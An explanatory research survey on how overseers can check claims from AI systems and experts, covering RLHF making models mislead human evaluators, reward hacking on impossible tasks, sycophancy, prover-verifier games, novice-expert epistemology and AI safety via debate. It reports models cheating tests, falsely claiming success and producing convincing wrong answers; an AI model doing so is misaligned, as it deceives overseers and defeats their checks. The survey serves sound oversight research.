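The best-known experiment on this effect used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the common method of training a model on people's preferences, often using a program in place of the people. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, asked people to judge a model's answers before and after this training. In one task, 35 evaluators had three minutes to judge an answer to a question about a long text. In the other, ten students had ten minutes to judge a computer program, which they could run and test.

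The training made evaluators approve more answers but barely made the answers more accurate. The table shows how often evaluators approved wrong answers on problems the model got wrong both times.

| Task | What the training rewarded | Wrong answers approved before | Wrong answers approved after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a text | Arguments that imitated judges would accept | 41.0% | 65.1% |
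| Questions about a text | Answers that chatbot users would prefer | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | Passing the two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Even if the student evaluators had approved every right answer, their approval in the second row would have favoured "right" over "wrong" by only 1.4 to 1 after training, compared with 2.1 to 1 before. They spent slightly longer on the later programs and wrote slightly more tests, so they had not become lazier. Wen and colleagues warn that developers who look over a few examples may not notice the problem, because the same answers can mislead them too.

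Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious faults in the original experiment. They had planned to build on it, but noticed that their trained models gave the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time. This happened because the code cut the texts so short that some 86% to 88% of the questions became unanswerable, and the program that scored the answers was not given the text at all. A model cannot learn to answer correctly under those conditions, so it can raise its score only by making its answers more convincing.

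The critics fixed these problems and switched to a newer model for one of the two versions of the question task. Training then raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, and they no longer saw the score rise while accuracy fell. With the newer model, the pattern was absent even when they put the cuts back, though accuracy stayed close to chance. They didn't repeat the tests on people.

Wen and colleagues stand by their claim. In their reply, printed in *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, they say that training software commonly shortens texts, and that they withheld the text from the scoring program to imitate human judges who have no time to read it. Some judges are in that position. But the experiment then shows what approval training does when the model also lacks the facts, which is a much narrower finding than the title of their paper suggests.

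The programming result has held up better. The code cut off about a third of those problems too. The critics did not retest the result, but they would be "somewhat surprised" if the cut-offs explained most of the effect. The programming result is also the clearest case of a source learning to pass a check. The model trained on simple tests, which were mostly what the students wrote, and some wrong programs passed every test that a student wrote.

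*Machine Bullshit* (2025) later found related effects using other measures. Training on human feedback raised the share of answers with a perfect rating to more than 80%. On a set of shopping conversations, it also increased all four kinds of misleading language measured, including unverified claims and true statements chosen to mislead. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) offers an explanation for why AI systems often agree with users who are wrong. If the people who compare answers tend to prefer those that share their assumptions, the training rewards agreement. An overseer should therefore ask an AI system to assess two rival answers without first revealing which one they favour.

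### Checks that a source cannot predict

Random selection prevents a source from being careful only where the overseer will look. Suppose ten of a report's 200 claims are false. If the overseer always checks the first twenty, a source who knows this can put all ten false claims later, and the overseer will find none. If the overseer picks twenty at random after receiving the report, they have a 66% chance of finding at least one. The coin tosses in Freivalds' test serve the same purpose. An overseer who wants to concentrate on the claims that the report's conclusions depend on can list all of them and pick at random from that list.

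But a random draw only hides which claims the overseer will check. It doesn't help if false claims would pass the check anyway, as in the example with the 90% pass rate. In that case, the overseer needs a kind of check that the source has not learned to pass.

AI developers can keep some checks out of training for this purpose. These checks should work differently from the ones used in training. The programming experiment shows that new questions alone aren't enough, since the students' tests were new to the model but similar to those it had trained on. A withheld check also becomes less useful if developers keep discarding models that fail it, because they are then selecting models that pass.

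Tasks that nobody can complete make a useful check of this kind, since an overseer knows that any report of success is false. Bowkis and colleagues cite company reports from 2026 on impossible programming tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed success 29% of the time. Bowkis and colleagues consider many errors like these fairly easy to catch now, but expect that to become harder as the work becomes harder to verify.

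A detector also needs testing on the kind of fault it is supposed to find. Wen and colleagues tried a method that reads a model's internal activity. It had almost perfectly identified bad programs in earlier work, where the model had been deliberately trained to write them, but it did little better than guessing on the wrong programs from their own model.

### Training for answers that are easy to check

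Developers can also train a source to give answers that a weaker judge can check. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, did this at OpenAI with school mathematics problems. They wanted a judge that accepts the source's correct solutions and cannot be fooled by wrong ones, even from a source that is trying. A large model, the prover, writes the solutions, and a much smaller one, the verifier, judges them:

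1. Train the verifier to tell right solutions from wrong ones.
2. Train the prover in two roles. The "helpful" prover earns rewards for solutions that are right and convince the verifier, and the "sneaky" prover for solutions that are wrong and convince it.
3. Add the new solutions to the verifier's training material, train it again from its starting point, and repeat.

The prover and the verifier trained on separate sets of problems. Over several rounds, sneaky provers needed more and more training to find wrong solutions that fooled the verifier. A verifier originally trained with a thousandth of the prover's computing power worked well, but one trained with a ten-thousandth made the later training unstable, and one as large as the prover did not become harder to fool.

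Kirchner and colleagues also gave people 45 seconds to judge each solution. When they trained a model only to get the right answer, its solutions became harder to judge and eventually almost unreadable. The helpful prover's solutions stayed as easy to judge as those from before training, and were right much more often. People became worse at spotting the sneaky prover's mistakes in later rounds, though that result comes from a pilot study the researchers call potentially flawed.

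The helpful prover was still less accurate than the model trained only for right answers, a loss researchers call the legibility tax. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, avoided it by using two models. One solves the problem, and a "translator" rewrites the solution to make it easier to check, without changing the answer. Accuracy on the test problems was 57.0% before translation and 56.9% after. A single model trained by a method like Kirchner and colleagues' scored 22.3%. Kim and Lee did not test whether people find the translations easier to judge, which a human overseer would need to know.

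Both methods need many training problems with known answers and a verifier that can learn to tell right answers from wrong ones. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that most research on verifying AI output either uses verification only for training or assumes that whoever checks does so correctly. This assumption is reasonable for school mathematics, where a program can compare the final number with the answer key. It is much less safe for a person with two conflicting medical reports, who may misread a clear explanation. Some correct answers may also have no explanation short enough for a judge to follow.

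## The argument that novices should not judge content

A patient who might misread even a clear explanation has a simpler option, which is to ignore the doctors' reasons and follow whatever most specialists recommend. Some writers think that laypeople should nearly always do this. Put together, their work gives an argument with three premises:

1. Choosing well between experts' arguments takes expertise.
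2. Novices lack it, and often don't know what they are missing.
3. Novices who rely on their own assessment are therefore less accurate than they would be if they deferred.

If the argument is sound, an overseer should give up most cheap checks, because a check is an assessment of what the source says.

### Judging experts without their expertise

The philosopher Neil Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, considers it hopeless for a novice to settle the disputed question directly. He argues that Goldman's five kinds of evidence about the experts themselves don't help much either, because using them well also takes expertise. For example, agreement among experts counts for little if they copied one another, but scientists constantly and rightly depend on one another. A biologist with no special training in evolutionary theory accepts it partly on trust. Distinguishing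 this healthy dependence from herding takes detailed knowledge of the field.

Track records have a similar problem. If a mechanic's new brake pads work well, that shows the mechanic can fit brake pads, but the car may not have needed them. In scientific disputes, the experts may disagree about the record itself. Levy cites estimates that the 2008 recession led to at least 10,000 extra suicides and more than 250,000 extra cancer deaths, but he also cites evidence that total deaths tend to fall in a recession. If experts can't agree how much harm the last economic slowdown did, a novice can hardly judge forecasts of the harm from another.

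Levy accepts that people use credentials, track records and similar cues, but thinks they use them only to extend trust they already have. Someone who trusts the universities will trust a professor, and someone who trusts a dissident institute will trust the winner of its prize. Both use the same method, so it can't show which of them trusts the right people.

In a footnote, Levy concedes that choosing between two answers arguably takes less expertise than working one out, because the person choosing can build on whatever the experts agree about. Many simple checks rely on such agreement. Dieter Köhler and his critics, for example, disagreed about whether nitrogen oxides kill people but accepted the same rules of arithmetic. Nathan Ballantyne (2018), in *Epistemic Trespassing*, makes a similar point about Socrates, who exposed supposed experts in Athens by drawing out contradictions in what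 they said, which a person may be able to notice without any knowledge of the field.

An overseer can sometimes even test for an ability that they lack. Suppose a colour-blind man has two balls that look identical to him. One friend says that they are different colours, and another says that they are the same. He can test the first friend like this:

1. Show her the balls, one in each hand, then hide them behind his back.
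2. Toss a coin, and swap the balls if it lands heads.
3. Show them again and ask whether he swapped them.

If the balls are identical, she can only guess, and her chance of being right ten times in a row is 1 in 1,024. If she is right every time, he can reject the second friend's claim that there is nothing to see, even though he can't see a difference. But she might be telling the balls apart by a scratch, so he hasn't confirmed that they differ in colour.

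Another of Levy's arguments is harder to answer. He writes of track records that "were the criterion useful, we'd already have used it by now". The same reasoning applies to any quick check. If a quick calculation could settle a dispute, someone would probably have done it, so the disputes that last are mostly ones that such calculations can't settle.

This is a good reason to expect little from an afternoon of arithmetic on climate change. It applies much less to a claim that is new or that nobody has tried to test. Karen Hao's figure for water use in Cerrillos stood for six months before anyone publicly divided it by the population. An overseer should therefore consider how many people have already had both the chance and a motive to run the same check.

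### Anderson's criteria

The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson (2011), in *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony*, agrees that laypeople can't judge most scientific claims directly. But she thinks that anyone with a high-school education and access to the web can judge whom to believe, by looking into four things:

- Expertise. She ranks people on eight levels, from laypeople to leaders of the field, and gives much more weight to scientists who are active in research on the subject.
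- Honesty. Warning signs include conflicts of interest, faked data and quotations taken out of context.
- Responsibility. Trustworthy experts submit their work to other experts and respond to criticism.
- Consensus. Laypeople can look for reviews of the research, surveys of experts and statements from scientific academies.

Anderson applied these criteria to global warming, using only sources from a simple Google search. Through Wikipedia, she found a 2004 survey of scientific papers. Of those papers, 75% endorsed or assumed the view that humans are causing climate change, 25% took no position, and none rejected it.

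One of her warning signs is a way of arguing that she calls "dialogic irrationality", which means continuing to repeat a claim that others have publicly refuted, without responding to the refutation. In her example, someone who denies evolution says that there are no fossils of animals in transition between species. A palaeontologist describes a series of fossils leading from a four-legged land animal to modern whales, in which the hind limbs gradually disappear and the nostrils move to the top of the head. The denier then repeats the original claim. A layperson who knows nothing about fossils can see that this does not answer the palaeontologist.

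The denier could instead have replied, falsely, that two of the animals in the series were reptiles. Anderson says that this reply has the form of a rational response, so her test would not catch it. Levy expects practised dissenters to have such replies ready. They can also find allies with excellent credentials, such as Frederick Seitz, a former president of the US National Academy of Sciences. As with any check that a source can prepare for, passing Anderson's test shows little, though failing it is a bad sign.

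Checking the content can help here. The layperson can take a minute to look up the two animals in an encyclopedia and find that they were mammals. As Levy would point out, this relies on trust in the encyclopedia, but both sides of the argument may well trust it.

### Not knowing what you are missing

Ballantyne calls experts who judge fields where they lack competence "epistemic trespassers". His main example is Linus Pauling, who won Nobel Prizes for chemistry and for his campaign against nuclear weapons. Pauling later claimed that huge doses of vitamin C could treat cancer. When studies failed to find the effect, he accused the medical establishment of fraud and careless science.

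Ballantyne thinks that people who realise they are trespassing should usually become less confident. They can stay confident if they have good reason to believe that the other field has no relevant evidence, that their own evidence is conclusive, or that their skills carry over, but he thinks they rarely have such a reason. He leaves laypeople aside, but Levy extends the argument to them. If a Nobel-winning chemist is unreliable about medicine, someone with no scientific training is unlikely to do better.

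Ballantyne cites experiments on how badly skills carry over, and one is a warning for anyone who relies on arithmetic. Researchers included an odd question among ordinary mathematics problems for schoolchildren: if a ship carries 26 sheep and 10 goats, how old is the captain? About three-quarters of the children gave a number. One who answered 36 explained that adding was what you do in problems like this.

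An overseer can make the same mistake with two numbers from a report. For example, dividing a hospital's deaths by its admissions correctly gives its death rate, but doesn't show how dangerous its treatment is, because the hospital may take the sickest patients.

People who make such mistakes often don't notice them. Ballantyne refers to the Dunning–Kruger effect, named after two psychologists who argued that recognising a correct judgement takes the same knowledge as making one. Someone who lacks that knowledge makes mistakes and fails to see them. Kelvin, a physicist who overruled geologists on the age of the Earth, may be an example.

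In *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, Scott Alexander recalls reading Immanuel Velikovsky's *Ages in Chaos*, a work of pseudohistory, when he was young and finding it obviously correct. The rebuttals then seemed just as obviously correct, and the rebuttals to the rebuttals convinced him that Velikovsky was right after all. He now refuses to let arguments of this kind persuade him and simply accepts what professors of archaeology say.

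Alexander's reason is that false arguments about ancient history convince him as easily as true ones. The likelihood ratio of "this convinces me" is then 1, so his opinion should not change. The same applies to a juror or a patient who finds both experts persuasive.

But Alexander worked this out without learning ancient history, by reading other crackpots who all seemed to have overwhelming evidence for theories that excluded one another. Noah's Flood could not be a memory of both the fall of Atlantis and a change in the Earth's orbit. This was a consistency check, and his own judgement failed it. If five such theories all convince a reader, at least four of them are false. Novices can therefore sometimes find out that they are missing something, even if they can't tell what. Before trusting their reaction to a persuasive case for one theory, they can read the best cases for several theories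 that contradict it.

His policy is also narrower than it sounds, because he still trusts his own reasoning in most cases, except on notoriously deceptive arguments in fields he knows little about. He distrusts the feeling of being persuaded, but many checks don't depend on that feeling, such as dividing one number by another, which gives the same answer however well the author writes.

Anyone who relies on a quick check needs a reason to think it is good enough to answer the question. Ballantyne gives the example of a mechanic who knows two fairly reliable tests for an engine fault, one that takes five minutes and one that takes hours. If the quick test finds no fault, the mechanic can sensibly skip the long one. Ballantyne says this doesn't excuse trespassers, because they have no reason to think their own methods are good enough. An overseer who uses casting out nines has such a reason,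 because anyone can work out which errors it misses, but an overseer who judges that one expert's rebuttal "sounds stronger" doesn't know how often that judgement is wrong.

Others think the charge of trespassing is too easy to make. The economics blogger Noah Smith, in *Epistemic trespassing, or epistemic squatting?*, questions who gets to define the boundaries of expertise. Checking a multiplication in a toxicology paper, for example, doesn't require expertise in toxicology. Levy and Varley, in *Mind the guardrails*, argue that trespassers have the relevant skills and evidence more often than most philosophers have recognised. But they add that a trespasser needs a good sense of how and to whom to defer. An outsider who finds an apparent error should therefore take seriously any explanation experts in the field offer for it.

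### Outside tests and cognitive islands

How much a novice can check varies by field. In *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers*, the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen calls a field "obvious" if an ordinary adult can recognise its successes. Anyone can see whether an axe-thrower hits the target. Few people can follow an aeronautical engineer's calculations, but everyone can see that planes rarely crash, which is a reason to trust the profession and its licences.

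In a "subtle" field, outsiders have no such test. Nguyen writes that he can't tell a good proof in number theory from mechanically generated garbage. He can't judge particle physics either, but nuclear engineers rely on it, and anyone can see that reactors work. A subtle field without this kind of link to an obvious one is a "cognitive island", where only experts can recognise experts. Nguyen thinks morality and aesthetics are likely islands, and macroeconomics may be one.

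Trusting experts can make a person's errors worse on a cognitive island, where people have to use their own judgement to choose whom to trust. Someone with bad moral judgement will probably choose bad moral advisers, whose agreement then makes that person more confident. Nguyen calls this a runaway echo chamber and points out that it can trap even careful, honest people. Deferring is therefore no safer than judging for oneself if novices have only their own judgement to help them choose whom to defer to.

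Nguyen classifies whole fields, but an overseer has to judge particular claims, and these don't always follow the field.

| Claim | Type of field | Cheap check |
|---|---|---|
| "Your car will start now" | Obvious | Turn the key |
| "Your old brake pads were worn out" | Obvious | None, once the mechanic has thrown them away |
| "These two numbers multiply to give this one" | Subtle | Multiply them |
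| "This proof is valid" | Subtle | None for most people, unless someone has written it in a form that a computer can check |
| "This tax cut will create ten million jobs" | Perhaps an island | Compare with the number of people out of work, which tests the size of the claim but not whether tax cuts create jobs |
| "Euthanasia is always wrong" | Probably an island | Ask about similar cases and look for contradictions |

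An overseer can check a claim with little effort if it implies something that they can observe, calculate or look up, and that would probably be different if the claim were false. Claims about causes, or about what would have happened otherwise, often have no such implication, even in car repair. On an island, the overseer may be able to check only for consistency, and a person with terrible values can be perfectly consistent.

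### Jurors and opposing experts

Experiments can help answer whether novices do worse when they judge for themselves. The answer matters to American courts because jurors often have to assess scientific testimony. In *Daubert*, a 1993 case about such testimony, the Supreme Court considered an opposing expert an effective safeguard against junk science. The Association for Psychological Science's *Making Science Clear in Court* discusses two other possible safeguards, cross-examination and instructions from the judge.

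One experiment tested the Court's assumption by giving mock jurors a written trial transcript. The researchers varied the quality of the research behind a defence expert's testimony. Some transcripts included no opposing expert, some included a standard prosecution expert, and some included one who addressed the defence expert's methods.

An opposing expert made jurors sceptical of all the expert testimony, but no better at noticing flaws. Jurors who read an opposing expert's testimony gave more guilty verdicts, whether or not that expert had discussed the methods, and whether or not the defence expert's research was sound.

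A hypothetical example shows why the difference between doubt and discernment matters. Suppose jurors believe 80% of both sound and flawed testimony. If an opposing expert lowers both rates to 50%, the jurors are more cautious, but they are still as likely to believe flawed testimony as sound testimony. If the rates instead fall to 75% for sound testimony and 25% for flawed, jurors are three times as likely to believe testimony when it is sound.

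A later experiment, in which 155 mock jurors considered a sexual assault case, seems more encouraging. The prosecution relied on invalid testimony about matching hairs. Jurors gave more not guilty verdicts when a defence expert explained the method's limits, while instructions from the judge had no effect. The researchers concluded that the defence expert had educated the jurors. But the hair testimony was always invalid, so general doubt would have produced the same result. In both experiments, the verdicts moved towards the side that had called the second expert.

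These results support the sceptics about one kind of judgement, since hearing one expert criticise another did not reliably help novices tell good science from bad. But the experiments tested how jurors react to criticism, not whether they can carry out a check with a definite result. Levett's *Evaluating and improving the opposing expert safeguard against junk science* reports three studies of why the safeguard fails, and notes that people can learn to judge scientific quality better.

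### Predicting which findings will replicate

Laypeople did slightly better when they judged findings one at a time. *Laypeople Can Predict Which Social-Science Studies Will Be Replicated Successfully* (Hoogeveen, Sarafoglou and Wagenmakers, 2020) described 27 well-known findings to 233 people without a doctorate in psychology. The participants predicted whether other researchers had got the same result when they repeated each study. They were right 59% of the time from a description alone, and 67% when they also knew how strong the original evidence was.

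If laypeople were equally accurate about successes and failures, their predictions have a likelihood ratio of about 1.4 without the extra information and 2 with it. That is weak evidence, but it is better than believing every published finding, which doesn't separate the good ones from the bad at all. The result shows that novices' impressions of content can carry some information, and that one relevant fact about the evidence can make those impressions more useful. It doesn't show that laypeople should prefer their own judgement to a specialist's, since a specialist may well predict the same findings better.

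### When experts disagree

Telling novices to defer doesn't help when the experts are evenly split. Anderson advises laypeople to suspend judgement until a consensus forms, and Hardwig also advises suspending judgement when nothing ranks one expert above another. But a patient with two conflicting diagnoses may have to choose a treatment before the experts agree.

The alternative to the patient's own assessment is then a coin toss, which is right half the time. Suppose the patient has a check that 95% of true claims and 20% of false claims pass, and tosses a coin whenever both diagnoses pass or both fail. If the results are independent, the patient will choose correctly 87.5% of the time. If the mistaken doctor has learned to make false claims that pass 90% of the time, the figure drops to 52.5%. The check is then barely worth the trouble, though it is still slightly better than a coin toss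 alone.

### When a check should outweigh a consensus

The sceptics' case is much stronger against a novice who disagrees with nearly all the experts in a field. Köhler, Hao and the black plastic study each made their own mistake, and finding it didn't overturn a consensus. Köhler was himself the dissenter. Anderson thinks a consensus can survive a few errors, or even some dishonesty, among the scientists who share it. Levy makes an exception for fields with clear signs of corruption, such as a bad overall track record.

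A narrower rule still holds. A novice should move away from an expert consensus only if a claim the consensus depends on fails a check that true claims rarely fail. Being persuaded by a dissenter is not enough, nor is finding that the dissenter's own claims pass.

How far the novice should change their view depends on how sure they were of the consensus and how often such a check rejects a true claim. A true claim may fail because the novice misread a unit, didn't know a convention or, like the children with the sheep and goats, did a calculation that had nothing to do with the question. The table is based on the generous assumption that every false claim would fail.

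| Confidence in the claim before the check | After it fails, if 1 in 5 true claims would | If 1 in 20 would | If 1 in 1,000 would |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 79% | 49% | 2% |
| 99% | 95% | 83% | 9% |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 98% | 50% |

A novice who gets such checks wrong one time in 20 should therefore still side with a consensus they were 99% sure of before the check. They can justify a bigger change in confidence by making a false alarm less likely, for example by asking someone else to repeat the check from the original documents.

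These figures apply only to the claim that failed. A consensus often rests on several independent lines of evidence, and if one fossil in the whale series turned out to be misdated, the case for evolution would hardly change. A novice who stops accepting the consensus should suspend judgement, or check the critics' claims just as hard before accepting them, unless the critics' answer is the only other possible one.

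The novice can also take the result to the experts, who can then point out a misread unit or admit a mistake, as Köhler and Hao did. If nobody replies, the novice has learned little, because well-known experts receive far more mistaken objections than they have time to answer.

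## Debate as a way of finding something to check

An expert has little reason to answer a stranger's objection, but a rival expert has good reason to look for mistakes and knows much better where to look. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed using this rivalry to supervise AI systems that know more than their overseers. Each debater tries to show the judge a mistake in the other's case that is narrow enough for the judge to recognize.

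1. Two debaters see a question and state their answers.
2. They take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
3. The judge decides which debater said the most useful true things.
4. One debater's win is the other's loss, and training rewards winning.

A debater needs to find only one flaw and loses by switching to a new answer halfway through. The debate therefore follows a single line of argument instead of covering everything relevant to the question.

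A debate should end when neither side can change the judge's mind, which may be well after the judge first feels sure. In one of the paper's examples, Alice recommends Alaska for a holiday and Bob recommends Bali. Bali sounds better until Alice points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time. Bob then mentions the express passport service, and Bali sounds better again.

### Two disputes about numbers

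The study of black plastic utensils, with its two mistakes, would have been a good subject for a debate. Suppose Alice claims, as the study first did, that someone who cooks with a contaminated utensil takes in 83% of the limit for a flame retardant, and Bob claims the figure is about 2%.

1. Bob asks for the numbers behind the 83%. Alice gives an intake of 34,700 nanograms a day and a limit of 42,000.
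2. Bob disputes only the limit, which he puts at 420,000.
3. Alice explains that the limit is 7,000 nanograms per kilogram of body weight, for an adult who weighs 60 kilograms. Bob accepts both factors.
4. They now disagree only about what 7,000 × 60 is, and the judge can work that out.

Alice loses, but this doesn't prove Bob is right. If he had claimed 8%, which corrects the limit but not the intake, he would have won in the same way. To beat that claim, an opponent would have to know that the researchers had misread a formula in an earlier paper, and show the judge the formula, which few judges would have found themselves. So how much a debate uncovers depends on how well the opponent knows where to look.

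Larger calculations take more rounds. Irving and colleagues use the example of counting prime numbers, which are divisible only by 1 and themselves. Suppose Alice says there are 19 primes from 1 to 64, when there are actually 18, because she wrongly included 57. In each round she gives a count for each half of the disputed range, and Bob says which half is wrong.

| Disputed range | Alice's count | First half | Second half | Bob disputes |
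|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–64 | 19 | 11 | 8 | 33–64 |
| 33–64 | 8 | 4 | 4 | 49–64 |
| 49–64 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 57–64 |
| 57–64 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 57–60 |
| 57–60 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 57–58 |
| 57–58 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 57 |

In each round, the judge checks that the counts for the two halves add up to the count Alice is defending. If her total is wrong, the count for at least one half must be wrong too, so she can't hide the error by splitting the range. At the end, Bob points out that 57 is 3 × 19. Six rounds are enough for 64 numbers, and twenty for about a million.

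Irving and colleagues show that, with perfect debaters, a judge with limited computing power can settle any problem in PSPACE. PSPACE is the class of problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. It includes all of NP, the problems whose solutions are easy to check, and probably many more.

### Is lying harder than refuting a lie?

The proposal relies on the premise that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues regard this as something to test in each setting. They tried it informally with a photograph of a cat or a dog that only the debaters could see. If Alice says a spot is the cat's green eye, Bob might lie and call it a blade of grass. Alice can then ask why the green stops just above and below the spot. Bob then needs a new lie that also fits the rest of the picture.

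In a more formal test, the judge was a program that identified handwritten digits from six pixels. It was right 59.4% of the time with random pixels, and 88.9% of the time when an honest debater and a liar took turns choosing them. The comparison isn't quite fair because in the debate the judge chose only between the two digits the debaters had named. Accuracy fell to 74.4% when the liar didn't have to name a digit in advance and the judge could pick any of the ten. Making the liar commit to an answer first therefore accounted for a large part of the improvement.

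The premise may fail because human judges tend to accept arguments for what they already believe, so a popular falsehood may be easier to defend than to refute. Irving and colleagues also worry about conclusions that rest on many weak pieces of evidence, since a debate follows only one line of argument.

### Flaws that nobody can find

Bob won the argument about primes because he could count them himself and see which half was wrong. If a flawed argument is large enough, its critics may know it contains a mistake but be unable to find it. AI researchers call this the problem of obfuscated arguments. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) explains it with an example credited to the researcher Beth Barnes.

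Suppose Alice claims that a 600-digit number is prime, when it is the product of two large primes. She divides the smaller numbers into ranges and says that none contains a factor. Alice and Bob can both use a quick test to learn that the number isn't prime, but the test doesn't reveal the factors. To identify a range where Alice is wrong, Bob would have to find a factor, which is practically impossible for a number like this. If he picks a range at random, he will probably pick one where Alice is right, and lose the debate.

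Here Bob could ask the judge to run the quick test instead. But in a long argument about medicine or economics, he may have only a well-founded suspicion. False claims then survive a debate almost as often as true ones, so survival is hardly evidence that a claim is true. The problem also arose unintentionally in earlier experiments.

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) formalized the idea that telling the truth should be easier than lying. It requires that an honest debater be able to win with limited computing power, even if the opponent's is unlimited. The protocol does this by having the debaters write out the whole argument in a form that people can judge. For a large change to a program, they would have to document how and why every part works.

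### Prover-estimator debate

The 2025 protocol avoids that work because Bob only has to estimate how likely each part of the argument is to be true, instead of finding the flaw.

1. Alice, the prover, gives her answer and splits her case into a few smaller claims.
2. Bob, the estimator, says how likely the smaller claims are to be true, separately and in combination.
3. Alice picks one whose probability she thinks is wrong, and says whether it is too high or too low.
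4. She splits that claim in turn, and Bob estimates again. If his new estimates don't fit the old one, Alice gains in proportion to the gap, provided she named the right direction. If she named the wrong one, she loses by the same amount.
5. After several rounds the claim is small enough for the human judge, whose verdict takes the place of Bob's estimates.

Suppose Alice's case has ten parts that must all be true, and both debaters know that one is false but not which. Bob can give each part a probability of 90% and still say that all ten can't be true. Alice picks a part and says that 90% is too low. If the judge can settle that part directly, she gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the other time. Her average gain is zero, so hiding the flaw hasn't helped her.

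If all ten parts are true and Alice can show it, she gains 0.1 whichever part she picks, and Bob is penalized for his unfounded doubts. But the penalty is very small, considering that a 10% doubt about each part was enough to reject the whole argument. The protocol therefore works well only for arguments that Brown-Cohen and colleagues call stable. In a stable argument, if each part has at most a small chance of being wrong, the chance that the conclusion changes is at most ρ (rho) times as large, and ρ should be low.

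An argument that needs all ten of its parts fails if one of them is wrong, so its ρ is 10. The paper's example of a more stable argument is the claim that most studies find a drug effective, when two-thirds of them do. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn that claim, so its ρ is 4. Ignoring constant factors, training needs about ρ^d debates to give a useful signal, where d is the number of rounds. With three rounds, that is 64 debates for the drug claim and 1,000 for the ten-part argument.

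If Alice has only an unstable argument for a claim, the protocol rejects the claim even when it is true. This errs on the side of safety, but it works poorly for mathematical proofs, which one wrong step can ruin. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest leaving such steps to a computer proof checker. Their guarantee concerns the debaters' average rewards, so an individual verdict may still be wrong. A July 2026 revision corrected an error in the main theorem that came from the original definition of stability.

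### How much the judge has to read

Debate saves the judge little work if the judge must read everything the debaters write. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) calculate how little the judge can read and still decide correctly. They define the debate query complexity of a yes-or-no problem as the smallest number of bits (ones and zeros) the judge must read, from the question and the debate together, to do so.

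The main method is cross-examination. Alice writes down every step of a calculation, where each step combines two bits into one. Bob points to a step that he says is wrong. The judge reads the step's number, its two inputs and its result. For a calculation with s steps, the judge reads log₂(s) + 3 bits, which is about 23 bits for a million steps and 43 for a trillion.

No method can do much better. Each bit the judge reads has two possible values, so a judge who reads k bits can look at no more than 2^k different places over all possible debates. If the answer depends on every bit of a million-bit question, k must be at least about 20. By Brown-Cohen and colleagues' own formula, a harder problem may need a few times as many, although they say that around 20 bits are enough for a question of that size, however complex the problem is.

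Nearly all of those bits only direct the judge to a single step, and the verdict depends entirely on how the judge assesses it. A judge who gets one step in 20 wrong will pick the wrong winner in one debate in 20, however well the debaters argue.

The calculation also assumes that the debaters have unlimited ability, so Bob can always find the flaw. An obfuscated argument prevents a debater with limited ability from finding it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether debates between real language models need so little reading.

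### Experiments from 2022 to 2024

Early experiments found that debate improved judges' accuracy mainly when they couldn't see the text that would settle the question. In 2022, Alicia Parrish and colleagues gave people a short time to read a long story, then showed them one or two rounds of debate about it. The debate didn't make them more accurate. A year later, Julian Michael and colleagues hid the story from judges, and debate did help. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reports that Michael's team attributed the difference to the hidden story, longer debates and the judge's freedom to ask questions. In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues found gains with AI debaters and hidden texts, while a Google DeepMind team found smaller and less consistent gains when the judge could see everything. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps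 Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, suggest that some of the gains with hidden texts came from debaters passing on evidence rather than from better checking.

### People with strong beliefs

Many people have firm opinions about COVID-19, which is rarely true of a story they haven't read. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 34 people with mainstream views on COVID-19 and 34 sceptics to judge specific claims, such as that homemade cloth masks block viruses less well than surgical ones. The judges answered true or false, went through three rounds with GPT-4o, and answered again. Some sessions were debates between two copies of the model, while others were consultancies, in which the assigned side was right about half the time.

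Debate raised judges' accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while accuracy with consultancy fell from 61.4% to 60.0%. Judges with mainstream views ended 15.2 percentage points more accurate with debate than with consultancy. For sceptics the difference was 4.7 points, which could easily be due to chance.

The consultancy results show that finding a single advocate convincing is only weak evidence that the advocate is right. Consultants arguing for the truth changed a mistaken judge's mind 74.7% of the time, while those arguing for a falsehood changed a correct judge's mind 50.7% of the time. Judges were therefore only about 1.5 times as likely to change sides when the consultant was right as when the consultant was wrong.

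Judges were overconfident in both conditions. Their Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy. A judge with no information could score 0.25 by always saying 50%, which is better than the judges did after consultancy.

### Balanced beliefs and a coin toss

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) used ten less familiar subjects, including supersonic aircraft. They divided 507 people among five conditions, and each person judged one exchange. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the arguments. Judges chose between a true statement and a false one, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

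The researchers also arranged for about half the judges in each condition to start with a correct general belief about the subject and the other half with a mistaken one. Someone who thinks supersonic airliners never existed, for example, will probably misjudge a statement about how the United States regulated them. Accuracy before the debate was therefore close to 50% by design, so it doesn't show how much the public knows.

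With debate, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, a statistically significant gain. With consultancy, it went from 51.3% to 48.8%. The debate percentages fit a group of 92 people, with 38 right before the debate and 53 right after. If 92 people answered by tossing coins, 53 or more would be right about 9% of the time.

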